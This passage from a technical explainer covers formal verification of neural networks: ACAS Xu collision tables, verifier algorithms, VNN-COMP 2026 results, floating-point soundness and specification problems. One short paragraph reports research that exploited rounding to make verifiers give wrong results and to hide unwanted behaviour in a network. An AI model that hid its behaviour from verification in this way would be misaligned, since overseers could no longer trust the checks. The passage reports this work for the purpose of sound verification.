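A Safety Net combines a network with a small table of corrections. Engineers run the network on every state in the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system looks up the current state in the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination therefore agrees with the original table on every state in it, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs more corrections.

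Christensen, Stefani and colleagues published the first open-source version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They used HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had released because some of the real systems were not public. The horizontal networks matched their tables on 99.65% of states and the vertical networks on 97.77%. The networks and corrections together took up 4.76 MiB for the horizontal system and 222.83 MiB for the vertical one (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte).

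Christensen and colleagues describe these sizes as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one, compared with 4 GiB for ACAS X. But ACAS X is a much larger system whose tables include scores, while their final networks are trained to give only the best advisory, as the decision diagrams do. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take 2.1 MiB for the simplified horizontal system, which has 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680 states, and 34.8 MiB for the vertical system. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets that replace them.

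The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the one-byte list. They also warn that a Safety Net for the full ACAS X would be considerably larger than these. So far they have shown that the method gives exact agreement, but not that it uses less memory than storing the advisories directly. Decision diagrams have been shown to use less, on tables of nearly 90 million states.

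A 2021 version of the Safety Net gave a stronger guarantee. Its designers divided part of the input space into boxes and used verifiers to prove that the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box, including between grid points. If the verifiers could not prove this for a box, the designers stored the table's advice for it. The new version checks only the grid points and rounds every other input to the nearest one.

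### Does the advice prevent collisions?

Agreement with a table and collision avoidance are separate specifications. A property such as "advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead" concerns only a single decision. To prove that the aircraft avoid collisions, engineers have to model how they move after each piece of advice and how this changes the next inputs, repeating this until the encounter ends. This is called closed-loop verification.

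#### Collisions with the networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors make no errors.

The method works backwards from a collision, much as Dijkstra's method works backwards from the end of a program. A collision here means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The method divides all such situations into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, rounds those states to a grid, and runs the networks to see which of them would have led to the collision. It then repeats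 this second by second. If no earlier states remain, the set is unreachable. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a collision.

The search found such encounters within a minute, and they also ended in collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the drone is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The drone is already moving out of the intruder's path and would avoid a collision without any advice. The networks then advise a series of right turns that bring it back, and about a minute after the start the aircraft are 254 feet apart, which counts as a collision.

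In another case, the advice switches from weak left to strong right as the intruder's direction changes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect it also causes errors in their horizontal networks, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

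Random simulations would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same height, and found about 17 collisions per batch. The drone flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different heights, the simulations found only about one collision in every 14 batches.

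Bak and Tran also used the method to prove, in 32 minutes, that under their assumptions the system with rounded inputs has no collisions when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved that networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS avoid near collisions, within stated limits on how the aircraft move. For the horizontal system, they fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their approach can also allow for pilot delay and sensor error. A learned controller can therefore have a closed-loop proof, but only under specified conditions.

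Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the tables, so their results do not show whether the tables would have prevented the same collisions. Their method only requires running the decision rule on rounded states, so researchers could also apply it to a table or a decision diagram.

#### Questionable advice in the tables

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues compared the tables in the vertical-advice version of ACAS X with proofs about aircraft motion. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which following it is safe under stated assumptions. They proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

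A simple case shows what such a formula contains. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one is advised to climb at 25 feet per second. If its pilot reacts at once and increases the climb rate by 8 feet per second every second, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to be 100 feet above the other aircraft, the vertical distance that rules out a near collision. The advice is therefore safe only if the aircraft are at least about 5.6 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, or about 10.6 seconds if the pilot takes 5 seconds to react.

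Jeannin and colleagues compared their formulas with the advice of the version then under development and found conflicts. The table is not always wrong in these cases. The formulas require safety in every case that the assumptions allow, while the table's advice is based on a trade-off involving probabilities and the drawbacks of needless alerts. In some positions, no advice is safe. But the developers should be able to justify the table's advice wherever it conflicts with the formulas.

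An exact copy of a table preserves any bad advice in it. The checks on the decision diagrams and the Safety Nets would not reveal such an error, because they use the table as the specification. Boniol and colleagues raise this problem after finding that the tables violate some of the ten properties. They leave open whether the tables or a separate set of operational requirements should be the final authority.

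## How much can be proved about a neural network?

Verifiers can prove some statements about a network with 138 million parameters, but they fail on many questions about networks with fewer than 100,000. The difficulty depends less on the network's size than on the property being proved, the number of inputs and how the network combines its ReLUs.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the verification problem in its usual form. Given a network N, a condition Φ on inputs and a condition Ψ on outputs, does Ψ hold for N(x) whenever Φ holds for x? A verifier should return either a proof or a counterexample. For the learned clamp, y = x − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10), let Φ be 0 ≤ x ≤ 20 and Ψ be y ≤ 10.1.

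### Bounds for one ReLU

The earlier interval calculation gave outputs from −9.9 to 20 for these inputs, which neither proves nor refutes y ≤ 10.1. Let h stand for ReLU(x − 10). The upper bound of 20 comes from combining x = 20 with h = 0, although h is 0 only when x is at most 10. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it keeps only the ranges of x and h, not the relation between them.

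Splitting the problem at x = 10 restores the connection:

- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, then h = 0 and y = x, so y is at most 10.
- If 10 ≤ x ≤ 20, then h = x − 10 and y = 0.01x + 9.9, so y is at most 10.1.

The two cases cover every input, so this is a proof. The proof depends on keeping y as a formula in x. With plain intervals, the second case would still give an upper bound of 20. Cutting the input range into smaller pieces would lower this bound to 10.1 + 0.99w, where w is the width of the last piece. Pieces of width 0.1 are therefore small enough to prove y ≤ 10.2, but no width is small enough to prove y ≤ 10.1.

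Bound propagation keeps the formulas without splitting. It uses the fact that ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any number α from 0 to 1. For the clamp this gives h ≥ α(x − 10), and so

y ≤ x − 0.99α(x − 10)

The bound on y is 20 with α = 0 and 15.05 with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the right side becomes 0.01x + 9.9, which is at most 10.1, so one line of algebra proves the property. In a larger network, the method carries such linear formulas through every layer, and software searches for the slopes α that give the tightest bound.

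How a network is written also affects the proof. This network computes exactly the same function as the learned clamp:

y = 10 − ReLU(10 − x) + 0.01 · ReLU(x − 10)

Here both ReLUs lie between 0 and 10, so plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 10.1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a general result that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate the same functions as ordinary ones. But constructing such a network probably takes exponential time. According to the textbook, methods like interval analysis can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are loose, but they work well in practice.

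### Branch and bound

Bound propagation often fails when several ReLUs interact. Suppose the property is that the learned clamp stays within 0.1 of the exact one, x − ReLU(x − 10). The difference between the two outputs is

ReLU(x − 10) − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10)

This equals 0.01 · ReLU(x − 10), which is at most 0.1 for x up to 20. But a verifier may bound the two ReLUs separately because they belong to different networks. The best straight-line upper bound on the first is x/2, and α(x − 10) is a lower bound on the second. Even with the best choice of α, about 0.505, these give a bound of 5 on the difference. Splitting at x = 10 again solves the problem, since the difference is 0 on one side and 0.01(x − 10) on the other.

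Branch and bound automates this combination of bounds and splits:

1. Compute a bound for the whole problem. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and create one subproblem for each sign.
3. Repeat the procedure on each subproblem until it has proved all of them or found a counterexample.

Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a single linear function on that subproblem, and linear programming gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks with linear properties, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

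Verifiers differ mainly in how they choose splits and how fast they compute bounds. Ren and colleagues found that the bound usually improves with every split. In four of their five test networks, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths through the tree of subproblems, and in the fifth it never got worse along 72% of them. Their verifier therefore fixes several signs at once, skips the subproblems in between, and searches backwards if it has gone too far. This reduced the average time on 500 image problems by 17% to 30%.

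An older approach gives the whole question to a constraint solver. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended the simplex method from linear constraints to ReLUs. It first solves the linear constraints without requiring that h equal ReLU(z), then repairs the ReLUs that break this rule. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

Other solvers represent each ReLU with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For the clamp, with z = x − 10, the constraints are

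h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 10b, h ≤ z + 10(1 − b)

The constraints force h to be 0 if b is 0, and to equal z if b is 1. Some verifiers still use this method for small networks.

### The worst case

With k undecided ReLUs, there are 2ᵏ combinations of signs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but many of these are impossible. In the comparison of the two clamps, both ReLUs have the same input, so only two of the four combinations can occur. Similarly, one layer of 50 ReLUs with five inputs can produce at most 2,369,936 of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. This is one reason networks with few inputs are easier to verify.

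Katz and colleagues also showed in 2017 that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of hard problems. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange fixed gaps in the proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Take the clause "a or not b or c", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of such terms over all the clauses in a formula, so y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true. Network inputs can also be fractions, so a second output, y₂, excludes them. It is the sum of ReLU(v) − 2 · ReLU(v − 0.5) over all variables v. Each term is 0 when v is 0 or 1 and positive in between.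 Some assignment then makes the formula true exactly when some input, with every variable between 0 and 1, gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any such formula can be made true, and no known method does that.

Verification is not always as hard as the worst case. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, includes 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

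#### Comparison with programs

Symbolic programs are no easier to verify than neural networks in the worst case. The formulas that networks are translated into are themselves symbolic, and a program without loops can have 2ᵏ paths through k conditionals. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying programs with loops. But linear properties of feed-forward ReLU networks are always decidable. Bollig shows this by translating the networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic of addition and comparison that has a decision procedure.

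Programs are easier to verify in practice when programmers give them a useful structure. A program that clamps 100 separate readings has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but a proof about one reading applies to all of them. The programmer can also supply an invariant, as the seL4 developers did many times. In a trained network with 100 ReLUs, each output usually depends on all of them, and there is no programmer who could state a useful property of the intermediate values. The verifier has to find such properties itself, generally as bounds that may be loose. A badly organised program can cause the same problem.

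#### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, feeding some of the results from each step into the next. If sequences can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide in general whether some input produces a given kind of output.

A single number of unlimited precision can store a list of bits of any length. The number s starts at 0, and adding a bit b changes it to s/2 + b/2. Adding 1, 0 and 1 in turn gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The last bit added is 1 if s is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and changing s to 2s − b removes it. The full construction leaves gaps between the codes so that the network can read each bit reliably. Two such numbers can represent the tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of its reading head. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea in the 1990s to show that recurrent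 networks can simulate any computer program. A general verifier for such networks could therefore decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

A real recurrent network stores numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states and the theorem does not apply. If the sequences also have a fixed maximum length, engineers can write out all the steps as one large feed-forward network and verify it.

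### Local robustness

The most common property in network verification is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the network's classification unchanged. Let x₀ be a particular image and i the label the network gives it. The network is robust at x₀ for a distance ε if, for every image x whose colour values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε,

N(x)ᵢ > N(x)ⱼ for every other label j

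A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If ε is 1/255, each value can usually move one step up or down or stay the same, which allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. Testing all of them is impossible, but one proof can cover them. The proof does not cover images outside this neighbourhood, nor does it show that robustness is the right property to require.

A network's certified accuracy is the proportion of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks trained to be easy to verify. One classified 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With ε = 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds per image, its certified accuracy was 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images. A wider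 version classified 85.37% correctly, but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, and 14.33% of the images were unresolved.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP run each tool on rented computers of equal cost. Researchers write the questions in VNN-LIB, and each question has a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 questions in the main track in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bound propagation on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 questions (94%), proving that the network had the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

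| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
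| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |

Tools have made progress on the ACAS Xu questions, which Katz and colleagues wrote for Reluplex. Reluplex's original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. Three tools now solve all 186 questions within the time limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. In a new set of 50 questions about monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample to every one.

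The overall figure of 94% is less informative about networks in general. Nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those questions the winner's share falls to 91%. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed seven of the 24 sets of questions. Some sets leave out images that are easy to verify, which lowers the share. In the traffic-sign set, whose networks restrict many weights to 1 and −1, all 36 solved questions had counterexamples, so no tool proved that a property held.

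One set of 12 questions is about controllers for simulated machines rather than small changes to images. The task is to determine whether the controllers satisfy two safety conditions throughout a bounded range of states. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and refuting six, but the networks have only two to six inputs.

The previous year's competition had 16 sets of questions in its main track. α,β-CROWN won that one too, solving 2,575 questions, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Comparing the two years' totals does not measure progress, because the sets differ.

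#### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, in a set where the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

These counts include false proofs and counterexamples that failed when the organisers checked them. They probably omit some mistakes, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and so detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

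The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved the program correct, so the evidence for its reliability comes from tests.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Attention multiplies computed values by each other and uses exponentials, so fixing the sign of each ReLU's input no longer leaves a linear formula. Tools can split the ranges of values instead, but then finitely many cases are no longer guaranteed to settle every question. No one yet knows whether any algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and exponentials.

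The two vision transformers in the competition are far simpler than those in ordinary use. One has two layers and the other has three, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to analyse. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 200 questions concern robustness for ε = 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of them.

Another tool, ACT, answered "proved" for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The designers of the set removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would probably get the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

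*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such proofs to language models. It reports no unsound result for BERT-tiny, which has two layers and 4.4 million parameters, in 300 combinations of sentence and size of change. It also applies its method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, where the property to be proved is that the most likely next token stays the same. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and computing detailed bounds for all of them would take too long, so the method does this only for the 20 leading candidates and treats the others separately.

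These proofs cover small changes to the numbers that represent a text inside the model, but replacing one word can change those numbers by more than the proof allows. The proofs also cover one token at a time, whereas an answer may contain hundreds, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-2. No published proof comes close to covering the full answers of a model that size for all the prompts people might type.

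### When the computer rounds

The proof at the start of this section, that y ≤ 10.1, is correct for real numbers but fails for the same network in 32-bit arithmetic. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.99 is about 0.9900000095. For x = 20, the computer multiplies this by 10. The product is exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, 9.8999996 and 9.9000006, and the standard rule for ties selects the lower one. Subtracting it from 20 gives about 10.1000004, which exceeds 10.1. With exact arithmetic, the same stored weight would give 10.0999999.

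Such a small violation may not matter, but weights of very different sizes can make the error large. Consider

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

If a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x and then subtracts 16,777,216, its output y equals x in real-number arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so for every x from 0 to 1 the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and the network returns 0. A verifier could correctly prove over the real numbers that y ≥ 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1, although the deployed network violates this for every such x.

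In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this gap. They took images for which a complete verifier had certified the network as robust, and found nearby images that the deployed network misclassified. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. That year Dániel Zombori and colleagues used weights of very different sizes to hide unwanted behaviour from a complete verifier.

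In 2025 the competition's organisers also found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so it might violate the property on only one machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore counted the results twice. With no tolerance for rounding, they recorded 62 wrong answers across all tools. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth, the number rose to 495, because more of the claimed proofs had a counterexample against them.

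Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the question's conditions exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If that output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result cannot be used against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the output the organisers compute is also rounded. For the learned clamp, x = 20 could still count as a counterexample to a correct proof about real numbers.

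There are several ways to make a proof apply to the deployed network:

- **Add a margin for rounding.** For inputs from 0 to 20, each of the clamp's three arithmetic steps introduces an error of at most 0.0000005. The deployed output is therefore at most 10.1000015, and an engineer can use that as the guaranteed limit.
- **Round the bounds outwards.** A verifier also rounds its own calculations, so it should round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that it handles floating-point arithmetic soundly on ordinary processors.
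- **Test every input.** If the system rounds its inputs to a small grid, as in Jia and Rinard's work on collision avoidance, engineers can run the deployed arithmetic on all of them.

For large networks, a margin must allow for the rounding error from many thousands of additions, whose order may change with the hardware or batch size. A bound that covers every order can be much looser than the actual error.

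### Certificates for proofs

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. Accepting a claim that no counterexample exists normally requires trusting the verifier, which may be a large program with bugs and rounding errors. A proof certificate removes most of the need for that trust by recording enough of the argument for a smaller program to check.

For the property y ≤ 10.1, the certificate can consist of two numbers, 0.99 and 0.01. The checker multiplies known inequalities by them and adds the results:

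0.99 × (h − x + 10) ≥ 0

0.01 × (20 − x) ≥ 0

The sum is 0.99h − x + 10.1 ≥ 0. Since y = x − 0.99h, it follows that y ≤ 10.1. The checker needs only exact multiplication and addition, and it does not matter how the verifier found the two numbers. CompCert likewise uses a proved checker to check the output of its unverified register allocator.

If the verifier splits the problem, the certificate contains a tree of cases with a list of multipliers for each final case. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input. For hard questions the tree can be very large, so producing and checking it takes time and storage.

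Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2022. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for them in the theorem prover Imandra, using exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal. A certificate that treats the network as a function on real numbers would still not account for the clamp's output of 10.1000004, so the property it certifies has to include a margin for the network's own rounding.

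## Where does the specification come from when a task is learned from examples?

To prove that a neural network does its job, someone must first state the job precisely. For many of the tasks engineers give to neural networks, nobody knows how to do this, even if the network's semantics are exact.

### Sorting numbers and recognising pedestrians

A sorting program is correct if its output meets two conditions:

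- Each number is at least as large as the one before it.
- Every number appears as many times as it does in the input.

A correct sorting program returns a list that is in order and contains the same items as its input, including any duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list meets the first condition, and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Only the sorted list meets both. The conditions do not depend on how a program sorts, so they also apply to a network trained to sort. A learned function can therefore have a complete specification if the task has one.

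Suppose that a network in a car has to report whether a camera picture shows a pedestrian. The specification could be "the output is yes exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian". People understand this, but a verifier needs a condition on the numbers that make up the picture. Someone would have to define which arrays of numbers show a pedestrian, and the definition would have to deal with a child half hidden by a parked car, a person pushing a bicycle and a bus shelter poster with a life-size photograph of a man.

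Learned functions often lack a specification because of the problems engineers use them for. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes a consensus that machine learning is for problems where people have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. A definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels would nearly be an algorithm for detecting pedestrians, so people who lack the algorithm often lack the definition too. Bollig's example of dog pictures is similar. The ACAS Xu networks are one exception, because their developers trained them to copy a table that can also serve as their specification.

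### A data set as the specification

Engineers who train a pedestrian detector usually have a large set of pictures that people have labelled. They could use these as the specification and require the network to return the right label for each one. This requirement is exact, and anyone can test it by running the network on the pictures. But a program that stores the labelled pictures and answers "no pedestrian" to everything else would also meet it.

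The network also has to be right about pictures that nobody has labelled. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes making this explicit by writing the verification problem as

D, M ⊨ P

The formula means that the model M has the property P, given the data D. D includes both the available data and the unseen data that the model will process in use. For an ordinary program, P usually covers all inputs of some type, such as all integers. Wing argues that a learned model should work only for the kinds of data that real-world phenomena produce. For example, a hiring tool that is fair to one population of applicants should also be fair to similar populations in future, so someone has to define which populations count as similar.

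Wing also points out that specifying D can be circular, because any description of unseen data rests on assumptions, and these may be the same ones the engineers used to build the model. If they forgot about snow when they collected pictures, they may forget about it again when they specify D. She suggests checking the description with separate statistical methods, or starting with one small enough for people to inspect and refining it step by step.

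### Local robustness

Most research on network verification has used local robustness instead. According to Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, researchers settled on it because a full specification is often impractical for images and text, while robustness remains well defined. They state it as follows, where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs:

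for every x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

The formula does not mention the correct label. A classifier f that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture never detects a pedestrian, but it is robust at every picture and for every ε because f(x) and f(x′) are always equal.

Only a constant classifier can be robust at every possible picture. Suppose that f gives picture a the label "pedestrian" and picture b the label "no pedestrian". We can change a into b in steps no larger than ε. If f is robust at every picture, no step changes the label, so a and b have the same label, which contradicts the assumption. The hospital alarm with the rule `temp > 38` is also not robust at 38, and nobody would want it to be.

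Certified accuracy avoids both problems because it requires robustness only around test pictures and requires the correct label there. But if a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than the usual limit of 1/255 or 2/255 of the pixel range, so the proof no longer applies.

Which changes should leave a label unchanged also depends on the task. In Wing's example, a system that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent, but a quality-control system in a car factory should not. She suggests requiring robustness to meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening an image, and not only to small changes in arbitrary pixels.

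Komendantskaya draws a more positive conclusion from robustness, namely that someone has to write down properties for learned functions as well as for ordinary programs. Robustness concerns inputs outside the data set, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone, and even very accurate networks lack it.

### Monotonicity and physical limits

Other requirements can come from knowledge of the subject. If a network estimates a car's stopping distance, a higher speed should never give a shorter distance when the other inputs stay the same, a property called monotonicity. The distance should also never be negative. Both requirements are easy to state for all inputs, but they don't ensure accurate estimates, since a network that always returns 50 metres meets them.

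Komendantskaya gives an example with a more useful guarantee. A car with a neural controller approaches another car moving at a constant speed. Let v be the speed at which the gap is closing, p its size and B a fixed braking rate. If the car brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/2B before the cars stop getting closer. For v = 10 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, this is 100/10 = 10 metres. She requires the network to brake at rate B or harder whenever p is greater than v²/2B. If it does, a gap of 12 metres at that speed never falls below 2 metres, and the same argument covers every other speed and gap that meets the condition.

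This requirement rules out a collision under the stated assumptions, but it does not describe good driving, because a controller that always brakes at rate B satisfies it. Komendantskaya's toy network imitates that controller, and she notes that realistic training data would be less trivial.

Partial requirements such as these are still worth checking because any violation is a fault, but meeting them all doesn't ensure that a network is of any use for its task.

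### Requirements on the whole system

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that it may be unnecessary to specify the learned component formally, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For a self-driving car, the requirement could be to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, which doesn't mention pictures or pedestrians.

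Engineers can then work out what the detector must do. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and must stop at least 2 metres from a stationary object. Braking takes 20²/16 = 25 metres. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before braking. The detector must therefore report every object in the car's path by the time it is 37 metres away.

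This requirement is much easier to meet than the original. The detector no longer has to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist or a fallen tree, and it can miss an object 100 metres away. But a verifier still cannot use the requirement, because nobody has defined which pictures show an object 37 metres ahead. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers need some specification of the component to test it. They suggest that an approximate specification, inferred from the system's behaviour, could be enough.

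Checking a requirement on the whole system also requires a model of its surroundings. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues say it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. Engineers often handle uncertainty by letting the modelled surroundings do anything within broad limits, which makes a successful proof stronger. But if the model lets other cars swerve at any moment, an accident is always possible, and the verifier reports so many unrealistic failures that its results are useless.

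### The embedding gap

Even when people can state a requirement in ordinary units, the network may use different ones, which creates the embedding gap that Cordeiro and colleagues describe. Engineers often rescale a network's inputs in separate code, and Alberti and colleagues point out that the verification query usually omits this step. Their platform, CAISAR, can add such steps to the network's graph before passing it to a verifier.

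Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, present a language for writing the requirement once, in the units of the problem. They divide the proof for a program with a neural component into three parts:

1. If the component has the property Φ, the whole program has the property Ψ.
2. If a network has the property Ξ, the component built from it has Φ.
3. The actual network has Ξ.

Ψ and Φ are stated in the terms of the problem, such as metres, while Ξ describes the network's own numbers. Proof assistants suit the first part and network verifiers suit the third. Neither kind of tool is well suited to the second part, where the embedding gap lies.

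#### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide, where a crosswind pushes the car sideways. A small network takes the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. Ψ states that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

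Φ concerns only the controller. Let r be the current reading, q the previous one and c the controller's output. If r and q are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then

−1.25 < 2r − q + c < 1.25

Arithmetic shows why this is enough. With no change in wind or steering, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last, so its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. The controller adds c, and the wind can add up to 1. Using readings in place of true positions introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which keeps it on the road. The same argument then applies to the next step.

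The network does not receive metres. Other code first converts readings between −4 and 4 into numbers between 0 and 1, so r = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's inputs. Vehicle makes the substitution automatically and asks the verifier Marabou to look for a counterexample. Writing y₀ for the output, one of its two queries is whether x₀ and x₁ can lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625 with

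16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

This is the condition 2r − q + c ≤ −1.25 in the network's units. Few people would recognise it as a statement about staying on a road, and Vehicle's users don't normally see it.

Vehicle also turns Φ into a score of how badly a network violates it, which engineers can use in training. It then exports the verified result to the proof assistant Agda for use in proving Ψ. Without such a tool, people write the requirement separately for training, verification and the final proof, and have to judge informally whether the three versions agree. Vehicle records a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

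Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and verification are correct, but did not prove this for the export to Agda. The final proof also depends on Marabou's result being correct. It treats the network's numbers as real numbers, so it does not cover rounding errors.

Vehicle's developers acknowledge that it does not easily apply to computer vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness. In the crosswind example, one line of algebra converts metres into network inputs. For the pedestrian detector, Vehicle could handle a similar step, such as scaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. But no formula converts people on a road into the pixels of a photograph, so the proof does not cover what "pedestrian" means.

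### Symbolic systems and the world

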